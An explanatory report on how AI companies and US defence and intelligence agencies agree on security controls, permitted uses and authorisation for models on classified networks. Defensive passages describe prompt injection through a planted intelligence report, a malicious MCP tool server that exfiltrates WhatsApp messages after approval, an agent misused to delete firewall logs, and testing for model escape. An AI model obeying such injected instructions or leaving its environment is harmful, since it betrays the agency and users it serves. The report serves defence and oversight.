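# How AI Companies and National Security Agencies Agree on Secure Deployment

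## The parties, the kinds of expectation and how the relationship began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used general-purpose AI models from private companies since 2024, some of them on classified networks. The companies that build these models (the providers) made most of them for the general market. Neither the providers nor the agencies can predict exactly what a model will do in a new situation by inspecting it. Before a model enters a sensitive setting, the two sides therefore have to agree on how to protect it, what it is able to do, what the agency may use it for, and what role the provider keeps after delivery. They write some of these terms into contracts, while others come from security rules that apply to any software or from voluntary testing agreements. Much of the detail is secret.

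### Models, weights and classified networks

Most of the models are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text until they can recognize patterns in language and produce answers that resemble a person's. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US military, explains why these models need watching. Given access to other software, Claude can carry out tasks without continuous direction. Like any such model, it can also depart from what its trainers intended or repeat mistaken judgments from its training data, and the risk increases when humans supervise it less.

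Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent or any filters the developer placed around it. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, classed weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's capabilities.

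Safeguards are technical measures that limit what a model does. Anthropic trains the commercial Claude to follow human intentions and runs separate software that looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The company also has a usage policy, which sets written rules for what customers may do. On military systems, the policy is binding only as a contract. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot enforce the policy there by technical means and cannot directly see how the military uses the model.

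A classified network is a set of computers that the government keeps separate from the public internet and opens only to people with a security clearance. The military grades its cloud systems by Impact Level (IL). IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and IL6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. A provider that monitors its commercial traffic and updates its models whenever it likes may not be able to do either on a classified network.

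### Who decides what

The Department of Defense (DoD), which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys models and decides how its staff use them. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for speeding up the department's use of data and AI. The office can also buy on its own authority, which it used to make the department's first large awards to frontier AI companies (CDAO, 2025). More senior officials handle the bigger policy questions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the department's standard for AI contracts in January 2026, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic over its terms.

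The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. President Biden told its AI Security Center to build classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump also told the NSA and other agencies to help willing companies secure their models and to write standard test methods for national security use. Under Executive Order 14409, on AI security, the NSA's director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) dates the order to June 2, 2026.

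The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It examines frontier models for dangerous capabilities, by agreement with their developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI [sic] partnership* (2026) describes one of its newer joint projects, a test from Scale AI to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. CAISI does not approve models for military work. In 2024, Biden specified that the institute's responsibilities did not include evaluating systems for the government's own national security use. He left that to whichever agency was considering the system, so a provider whose models have been through CAISI's tests still has to satisfy its customer.

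The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Energy Department have narrower roles. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, mostly advises. Under the 2024 memorandum, CISA, DoD, the NSA and the FBI were to publish guidance on known AI vulnerabilities. The Energy Department tests models for nuclear and radiological risks, which requires access to restricted weapons data.

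Providers choose which models to offer, how to train them and what usage policy to attach, but they often have no direct dealings with the people who write the prompts. In November 2024, Palantir, a data software company, announced that it would bring Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. Anthropic supplied the model, Palantir built it into its own software and hosted it in an environment accredited at IL6, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) provided the underlying cloud services. An analyst in such a setting works in Palantir's product, and it was the platform partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for DoD work. Other go-betweens include Ask Sage, which powers an Army workspace for language models, and the Maven Smart System, one of DoD's data and AI platforms. When a host and an integrator are both involved, it takes some care to establish who can update a model, read its logs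 or switch it off.

### Four kinds of expectation

*Security of the system* covers the people, buildings, cloud services and weights. It is the most settled of the four because agencies had rules for clearances and cloud services long before language models existed. AI-specific rules are newer. Biden ordered minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems in 2024, and in June 2026 Trump ordered a strategy, due within 120 days, with baseline AI security practices.

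*Knowledge of the model's capabilities* means knowing both whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network and whether it is reliable enough for the agency's task. A model can pass a weapons test and still be too erratic to help choose targets. The provider usually knows the most about both, and DoD has tried to buy that knowledge. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes contracts from July 2025 in which four companies agreed to brief DoD on how their models perform and to run "risk forecasting" exercises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence. Her objection is a good reason to add outside tests but a weaker reason to drop the briefings,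 since outsiders rarely know a model as well as the people who trained it.

The two sides start furthest apart on *permitted uses*, because a provider begins from its usage policy and an agency from the law. Early on, they compromised through exceptions to the provider's policy. In a June 2024 post, *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic said it would let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as finding covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. Its bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. DoD has since pressed for a contract standard of "all lawful uses", under which the law would be the only limit.

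*The provider's continuing role* covers support, updates, monitoring, and the power to change or withdraw the model after delivery. DoD wants providers to work closely with it, and under a contract amendment of February 27, 2026, OpenAI places engineers inside the military, including with combatant commands. But the government does not want providers to control the systems. In NSPM-11, Trump directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The more a provider's engineers do to keep a system running, the more carefully the limits on their work need to be written down.

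A deployment can meet one of these expectations but not another. Claude's history at DoD is the best documented case because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

| Expectation | What happened with Claude at DoD |
|---|---|
| Security of the system | Met. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude was authorised for IL4 and IL5 data and for FedRAMP High, the top security tier for unclassified federal cloud services. |
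| Knowledge of capabilities | Largely met. Government customers gave only positive feedback on performance, and Hegseth spoke of "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic itself held that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. |
| Permitted uses | Not met. In autumn 2025 DoD asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. |
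| Continuing role | Disputed, then largely conceded. DoD argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and later backed away from the claim. |

The restrictions were in force when DoD granted the clearance and the authorisation, and DoD did not treat them as a security risk then. By the autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, DoD had changed its demands on use, although the model had not become less secure. Anthropic's refusal led to a break that ended up in court.

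Reflection, a young company backed by the chipmaker NVIDIA, may be an example of the opposite. DoD chose it for classified networks in May 2026, on terms of "lawful operational use". Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the company had not yet released a model to the public and asked what criteria it had met. DoD may well have tested something in private, but outsiders had no model from which to judge Reflection's capabilities.

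### From first use to the May 2026 agreements

Anthropic offered two Claude models to the intelligence agencies through AWS in June 2024, and Palantir's IL6 service followed in November. In *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic calls itself the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and dates its support for the military from June 2024, though offering models in a marketplace is not the same as deploying them. DoD has used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the work included intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

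The first US government testing agreements date from August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

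Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024. In it, he divided up the testing work and called for a governance framework covering every agency that uses AI in national security systems. The framework was to list activities too risky to allow and set minimum practices, including testing, human oversight and ongoing monitoring, for "high-impact" uses. Agencies would keep a yearly inventory of these uses and could grant waivers where a mission required it.

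The memorandum lasted less than twenty months. On June 5, 2026 the White House issued NSPM-11, in which Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that on its face covers the framework too. He ordered a new governance policy within 90 days and told agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, from several vendors. NSPM-11 replaces the call for a list of prohibited activities with a general bar on using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The public text assigns no task to the Commerce Department or to CAISI, which had been the main point of contact for developers under the old memorandum. The policy is also to have a classified annex.

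Between the two memoranda, DoD became a direct customer of the leading developers. On July 14, 2025, CDAO announced prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop AI agents for a range of missions. Under the contracts, the companies could also receive briefings on military operations and threats, and in return would advise DoD on its AI strategy.

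On May 1, 2026, DoD announced the next step, agreements to deploy AI on classified networks, with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. It added Oracle later that day. Anthropic was not on the list. The eight companies do different things, though the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes them all as frontier AI companies that will deploy their capabilities at IL6 and IL7. Explaining the choice on television, Michael spoke of open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies, and said that relying on any one partner was irresponsible.

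An announcement like this comes some time before a working system. A DoD spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details, and DoD gave no start dates or prices. In July Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were the same, complaining that DoD had disclosed little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". The Intercept has since obtained one contract for a classified deployment, OpenAI's, in which the "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out.

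## Agreeing on security controls for the model and its surroundings

The contracts for classified deployments are mostly secret, but the government's general advice on securing AI systems is public. Since April 2024, the NSA and its partners, including agencies in four allied countries, have published guides on deploying models, protecting their data and controlling AI agents (systems that act through other software). The guides are voluntary. In December 2025, Congress told DoD to write security requirements that AI contractors would have to meet, but set no deadline for them.

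### The April 2024 guide, step by step

The starting point for a delivered model is the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which its AI Security Center wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run a model somebody else developed, on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. In its press release, the NSA (2024) named defence companies and the owners of national security systems as the intended readers. The guide does not cover organisations that only use an AI system deployed by others. When an agency uses Claude inside Palantir's product, much of the advice therefore applies to Palantir and AWS, and the agency has to make sure that they follow it.

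*Preparing the environment.* The same person should be responsible for the security of the AI system and of the organisation's computers in general. The deploying organisation should require the developer to provide a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. It should also consider its own security needs while drafting the contract. The technical preparation is mostly good practice for any sensitive software: running the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, setting the firewall to admit only listed connections, and using logins that resist phishing. The NSA and its partners also recommend a "zero trust" design, which assumes that an intruder has already got in or soon will. The organisation therefore needs a way to block a suspicious user immediately and, in a major incident, to cut off all incoming traffic to the model.

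*Checking the model and its origin.* A model arrives as a set of files, which may contain malicious code or differ from what the developer sent. The deploying organisation should verify each file with digital signatures and checksums (short codes that change if anyone alters the file), then inspect the model in an isolated development zone before moving it to the main network. These checks can confirm that the agency received what the provider shipped, but they are little help in detecting whether someone tampered with the training data to teach the model a hidden behaviour. The guide relies on supply chain reviews and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail, to address that risk. Both are much harder to write into a contract as pass-or-fail requirements.

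*Protecting the weights.* The organisation should encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. It should hold the weights in a separate enclave that only a few privileged users can enter, and never alone. Interfaces should return only the data a task needs, because an attacker can learn about a model from its answers. Where feasible, the organisation should switch off unneeded hardware connections and guard against side channels, such as signals that equipment gives off while it runs.

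*Securing the interfaces.* Other programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API). The organisation should authenticate every caller and screen inputs, partly to reduce the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. Screening is not guaranteed to remove that risk.

*Logging.* Logs should cover inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts. Staff should watch for repetitive or very frequent queries, which may be an automated attack, and for unauthorised changes to the model's settings. On a classified network, the logs will contain classified text, which the provider's engineers may not be cleared to read.

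*Updating.* The organisation should fully evaluate a new version's accuracy, performance and security before it goes live, and should be able to return quickly to the last version that worked. Each update therefore needs its own small approval process, which is one reason a model on a government network can lag behind the commercial one.

### What the guidance on data and agents added

In May 2025 most of the same agencies followed up with the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which lists ten practices for protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. Some, such as encryption and secure erasure of old drives, are standard for any sensitive database. Others deal with the data's provenance. System owners should log where data came from in a signed record that nobody can change without detection, and anyone who revises a dataset should sign the revision. The agencies also say that outputs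 should generally carry the same classification as the inputs, so a model's summary of a secret report would usually be secret too.

The data guide places more demands on providers than its predecessor did. Developers of a foundation model, a general model that others build on, should give assurances about their data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. The NSA and its partners advise customers to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate before using such a model. The certificate gives limited assurance because it covers only known compromised material. A company that trained on a large part of the public web can honestly sign it without having found everything an attacker planted there. Requiring the certificate is still useful to an agency because the company has to keep records good enough to support it.

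Another joint guide covers the AI supply chain. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* dates it to March 2026. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the agencies divide the chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and want buyers to base their questions and requirements for vendors on the risks in each.

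Agents required larger additions, because an attacker who fools an agent may get it to delete a file or approve a payment, whereas a fooled chatbot gives a bad answer. At the end of April 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) released guidance on this problem, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), together with the NSA, CISA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres. In one scenario, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

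Most of the new controls are ways to stop this kind of borrowed authority:

- Developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and operators should grant it only the permissions its task needs.
- Credentials for powerful actions should be issued for the occasion and expire when the job is done.
- System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.
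- Agents should run where they cannot write to the logs, and a human should review any request to delete a log.
- Operators should start with little access and little autonomy, and extend both only as evaluations support it.

In the introduction to their guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", though they acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in the defence sector. When the guidance came out, DoD had already ordered its prototype agents, and about five weeks later the White House pushed for rapid adoption in NSPM-11. An agency could start with harmless tasks and expand, as the guidance recommends. But an agency that connects an agent to classified files has gone beyond the advice its own government signed, and should record its reason.

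In May 2026 the NSA also published guidance on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools and data that Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. The guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that adoption has outpaced security. Authorisation is optional under the protocol, and many implementations do not check identity. Developers may leave out useful logs. A tool server that a user has already approved can often change what it does without new approval.

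The agency illustrates the last weakness with a demonstration on WhatsApp. Researchers connected an AI system to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server gave a harmless description of its tools at installation, but after its second use it switched to one that led the system to hand over the user's messages. A check at installation would have found nothing. The NSA recommends choosing projects that are still maintained, auditing their code and running the servers locally where possible. An agency that has approved a model and a cloud service still has to approve each connection between the model and its tools, and keep checking those connections.

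### Which of this anyone has to follow

None of the joint guides creates a legal duty or adds a penalty for providers that ignore it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" defence companies and owners of national security systems to review the data guide, and the NSA (2026) used the same verb for the agent guidance. An agency can make any of these practices compulsory by putting it in a contract, and existing rules for government networks apply to AI systems as they do to other software.

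Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, enacted on December 18, 2025. Two of its sections, both available in the online AI law collection AGORA, deal with AI security. Section 1512 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025)) gave DoD 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy. The policy must address AI-specific threats, including model tampering, prompt injection, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. DoD also had to review its practices and report the gaps to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026.

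According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), DoD must develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires, then amend its procurement rules or take similar action to make contractors implement it. The framework has to cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting, and it extends to the model's weights, source code and training data. Congress wanted the strictest tier to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, with priority for the most capable models. It also told DoD to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

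Section 1513 may not cover every company whose AI DoD uses. It applies to an entity that "enters into a contract or other agreement" with DoD to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. This clearly includes cloud hosts that contract with the department, but a provider that reaches DoD only through a partner, as Anthropic first did through Palantir, may have no such agreement. DoD could close the gap by making prime contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers, as is common in defence contracting, but the section does not explicitly require this.

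The public can't easily judge progress. Congress required DoD to report to its committees but not to publish the reports, so outsiders can't tell whether DoD missed a deadline or delivered a report confidentially. The 180-day deadline for the section 1512 policy was June 16, 2026, and the status update on section 1513 was due the same day. In August, three weeks before the section 1512 report was due, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still to come. The contractor rules may take much longer. *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that section 1513 has no implementation deadline and compares it with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), DoD's existing scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity. That scheme began with the defence act for fiscal 2020, took years to finalise, and still caught many contractors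 unprepared.

Lawfare identifies AI cybersecurity as an area where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, since Hegseth has made secure use part of his definition of responsible AI. Political resistance is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The DoD CIO, the office in charge of the department's information technology, has also issued a guide that helps system owners adapt existing cybersecurity controls to AI. DoD can build on this guide, though it does not by itself bind a model's developer.

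President Trump's orders of June 2026 take the same approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave DoD and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise cyber defence. Its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, so security duties will reach providers mainly through what the government buys. The baseline practices Trump ordered in NSPM-11 were due by October 3, and four senior offices had to review them before publication.

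A House Armed Services subcommittee text for fiscal 2027 includes sections on an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme and on a framework for deploying models rapidly. A separate Senate bill, as introduced, covers incidents at companies that supply frontier models to DoD, and counts theft of, or unauthorised access to, model weights as a "covered incident". LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the fiscal 2027 drafts also address autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI. An incident-reporting duty would fill a gap, because an agency deciding whether to trust a provider would want to know if someone had already stolen its model.

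NIST was supposed to supply more of the technical detail. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for one type of system. NIST proposed five AI overlays: one for language-model assistants, one for predictive AI, two for agents working alone or together, and one for AI developers. It aimed to publish a first draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covering the general method and predictive AI.

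As of October 20, 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only that outline and a concept paper from August 2025. The new name follows a presidential order of September 29 directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The delay matters to DoD because Congress told it to draw on NIST's 800 series where feasible, and the page has no public draft of the three overlays on assistants and agents, which are the closest to DoD's new deployments. Even finished overlays would be optional by themselves, since NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they need.

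### How strong an attacker the weights should withstand

A contract term such as "protect the weights" is usable only once the parties agree on which attacker they have in mind. The most widely used scale comes from RAND, a US research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest kind of attack that a system is likely to defeat, and roughly describes the attacker's resources at each level.

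| Level | Attack the system should withstand | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
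| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The advantage of defining levels by the attacker they must defeat is that a company has to argue that its security as a whole would stop that attacker, not just tick off a list of controls. The disadvantage is that nobody can fully demonstrate this, especially at the top level, where a successful theft might go unnoticed.

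Providers have mostly aimed for the middle of the scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 security standard, which has more than 100 controls. They include two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a large model. Anthropic designed the standard to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. The standard is close to SL3 but leaves out part of the insider threat.

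Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. The framework recommended SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for cyber and weapons risks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These levels are targets, and recommending them doesn't show that the company meets them.

These 2025 positions fall short of what national security use seems to require. The agencies' main adversaries are foreign intelligence services, which fall under SL4 and SL5, and the strictest tier in section 1513 is supposed to resemble the protection of national security systems. A government enclave may come closer to that than a company's own data centres. But the provider usually keeps its own copy of the weights, and a thief who wants the model will go for whichever copy is easier to steal. A thief who breaks into the agency's enclave may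 get classified documents and conversations as well as the model.

Strengthening only the enclave therefore leaves the provider's copy exposed, and a company would struggle to reach SL5 without help. In NSPM-11, the White House offered companies help that can include vetting personnel and improving the physical and cyber security of data centres. The government also has a duty to protect models. When developers give it early access to a model under Executive Order 14409, the White House makes that access subject to appropriate cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, since a model can also be stolen from an agency that holds a copy.

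### Dividing the work: an assistant with documents and tools

Suppose an intelligence agency wants an assistant that can search its reports, query a database and send messages to other offices. A provider supplies the model, and a cloud company hosts it in a government cloud. If an integrator such as Palantir works between them, it takes over much of the work on the interface and tools. The joint guides identify the chapters most relevant to developers, vendors and operators but do not assign each control to a party, so the table divides the controls according to who holds each part of the system.

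| Part of the system | Main controls | Who must run them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own copy of the weights | Few people with access, approval by two people, limits on outgoing data | Provider |
| Delivery of the model | Signed files, then verification and inspection in an isolated zone | Provider signs, host verifies |
| Weights in the government cloud | Encryption, separate storage for keys, restricted enclave | Host |
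| Interface to the model | Authentication of every caller, screening of inputs | Host |
| Agency's documents | Classification, record of origin, access limited to what each user may see | Agency |
| Tools | List of approved tools, narrow permissions, separate identity for the assistant | Agency sets the limits, host enforces them |
| Consequential actions | Human approval before a message goes out or a record changes | Agency |
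| Logs | Complete records that the assistant cannot alter | Host stores, agency reviews |
| New versions | Full evaluation before use, ability to return to the old version | Provider supplies, host installs, agency accepts |

A hypothetical attack shows how these duties depend on each other. A hostile government plants a report that it expects the agency to collect, and hides an instruction in the text to send the ten most recent files to an outside address. The assistant reads the report when an analyst asks for a summary. If the agency has marked the report as untrusted, the system can handle its contents cautiously. The host's filter may catch the instruction, or the model may ignore it because the provider trained it to. If both fail, the messaging tool should block any recipient that is not on the agency's list, and a human should have to approve the message. The host's logs should then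 show what the assistant tried to do.

The permission on the messaging tool is the most dependable barrier to this attack, because it works even when the attacker has fooled the model. The agency also controls that permission. The filter and the model's training reduce the number of attacks that reach the tool, but no party can promise they will stop every attack.

Some controls have no clear owner. Resistance to prompt injection is the obvious example, because the provider trains the model, the host screens inputs and the agency chooses the documents. After a failure, each can blame the other two. Responsibility for checking for poisoned training data is also unclear. Only the provider can examine the data, but the agency bears the risk, and the certificate that the NSA recommends covers only known problems.

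Nobody automatically monitors tools for changes after approval either. If the agency approves a database connector in March and its maker alters it in June, the change might not trigger a new request for consent under the protocol that the NSA examined. The host could freeze each tool at a tested version, but somebody would then have to test and install the security fixes.

Reviewing the logs requires knowledge that is split among the host, the agency and the provider. The host can spot an unusual volume of traffic, and the agency's staff can tell whether a search made sense for the analyst's job. The provider knows how the model behaves when someone is manipulating it, but may never see the logs. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that agents also produce long, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find. Unless the agency pays for cleared provider staff or trains its own people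 to recognise signs of manipulation, the logs may not be reviewed by anyone qualified to interpret them.

Updates raise a similar difficulty. The NSA and its partners want a full evaluation before each redeployment, which requires the provider's tests of the model, the host's security tests and the agency's tests on its own tasks. A new version could pass the first two and still handle the agency's documents worse than the old one. The agency is best placed to make the final decision if it has kept test tasks from its own work and secured the right to keep using the old version while it runs them.

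## Getting a provider and its model authorised for classified networks

As well as a contract with DoD, a company needs several approvals before its commercial model can run on a classified network. Separate officials have to clear the company, clear its staff, authorise the cloud service and approve the particular system in which the model will run. Most of these approvals predate language models and cover people and computers. DoD also tests how new models behave, but outsiders know far less about those tests than about the other steps.

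### Clearing the company and its staff

A company needs a facility clearance before its employees can work with classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of DoD, runs the process. Jones writes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, that a company cannot apply for itself and that a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it.

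DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025) lists the requirements for a facility clearance. The company must have a legitimate need for classified information, be organised and located in the United States, and have a record of lawful conduct. Its key managers must be eligible for clearances. It must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence "to a degree inconsistent with national interest". Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, a company under foreign influence is ineligible until it puts suitable security measures in place. This could affect AI developers that raise money abroad.

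The process is slow and hard to predict. DCSA's *Facility Clearance Roadmap* gives managers 45 days to submit their own clearance requests. The agency then has to finish its vetting, resolve any foreign influence and hold an orientation meeting. Jones reports that DCSA publishes no processing time and returns 67% of packages as incomplete. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret clearance took 18 months.

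None of the listed requirements concerns the quality of a company's product, so an AI company could in principle get its facility clearance before it finished training a model.

DCSA also decides whether individual contractor employees are eligible for access, judging them against 13 guidelines, according to its *National Security Adjudication Services*. DCSA's *FAQs* add that a cleared employee still needs a reason to see the particular information. In the dispute between DoD and Anthropic, the government argued that the company's foreign employees were a security risk. Anthropic replied that its personnel go through the government's own clearance vetting, according to AIChief. That is a fair answer about the employees, but DCSA does not inspect the code they write or the data they train on.

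Staff can also keep their clearances when an agency no longer wants their company's product. DoD was already trying to remove Claude from its systems when Anthropic said, in a court filing that longform.social quotes, that its staff still held their clearances.

### Authorising the cloud service

FedRAMP spares agencies from each assessing the same unclassified cloud service. It carries out one standard security assessment and puts the results in a repository that other agencies can use, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A provider usually needs an agency to sponsor it, and some agencies have declined because of the cost, including the cost of hiring extra staff.

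The Impact Levels add DoD's own requirements, which depend on how sensitive the data is. IL5, unlike IL4, is for "national security systems", a term that officials interpret differently. Carroll found that experienced programme managers often start at IL5 even when they may not need it, because moving up halfway through is more disruptive. Claude's June 2025 authorisations came from DoD and the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP.

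A higher level means better protection for the data, but it doesn't improve the model's answers, so a model that invents a source at IL4 can invent the same source at IL6.

GenAI.mil, an IL5 platform, gives some idea of the work involved. It opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini. Work on a version of ChatGPT began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July. It went live on August 31, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). SpaceX's Grok joined the same day, also at IL5, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs DoD's networks, builds the environment for each model, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The search for ways out partly tests the model,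 because an isolated environment is safer if the model does not try to leave it.

### The authority to operate

Even on an authorised cloud service, each system needs its own authority to operate (ATO), in which a senior government official formally accepts the cybersecurity risk of running it. Programme managers and contractors often assume that the cloud service's authorisation already covers their mission. The official considers the users and their procedures as well as the technology, so the same software normally needs another ATO for a different mission. Outside contractors may do the assessment, but they cannot accept the risk on the government's behalf.

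The team responsible for a system first decides how sensitive the system's data is, then selects security controls from NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000. Several hundred of these apply to most military and intelligence systems. Once the team has put the controls in place, an assessor checks them, which can involve anything from a phone call to a physical audit. An authorising official may then grant an authorisation to operate (ATO) for up to three years. A system that handles Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of classified intelligence that protects sources and methods, also needs an ATO from the intelligence community, which has its own officials and paperwork.

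Someone should ask at this stage whether the model is suitable for its task, but Carroll argues that assessors rarely combine knowledge of the software, the threats to it and the mission. AI makes the shortage worse, she argues, because understanding a model's training data or the limits of its decisions takes different skills from completing a compliance package. In her hypothetical programme for AI-controlled drones, the assessor has one or two weeks, does not know AI systems, and asks for documents that nobody can produce for such a model. The scenario is based partly on practitioners' experience and illustrates how an assessment can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

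### Where the model's behaviour comes in

The best public evidence of behavioural testing comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud companies and DoD test the security of each new Claude model and evaluate it independently before it goes into operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with other models' results and with human answers. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to DoD's feedback.

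The evaluations recur because Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model as it would ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which then goes through the full evaluation.

So at least for Claude, one of the authorisation steps covers the model's behaviour. The court relied on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. The ruling does not cover other providers' models, and the thresholds for passing are not public. In July 2026, Warren asked DoD what internal tests it uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a given task, and how it chooses among them.

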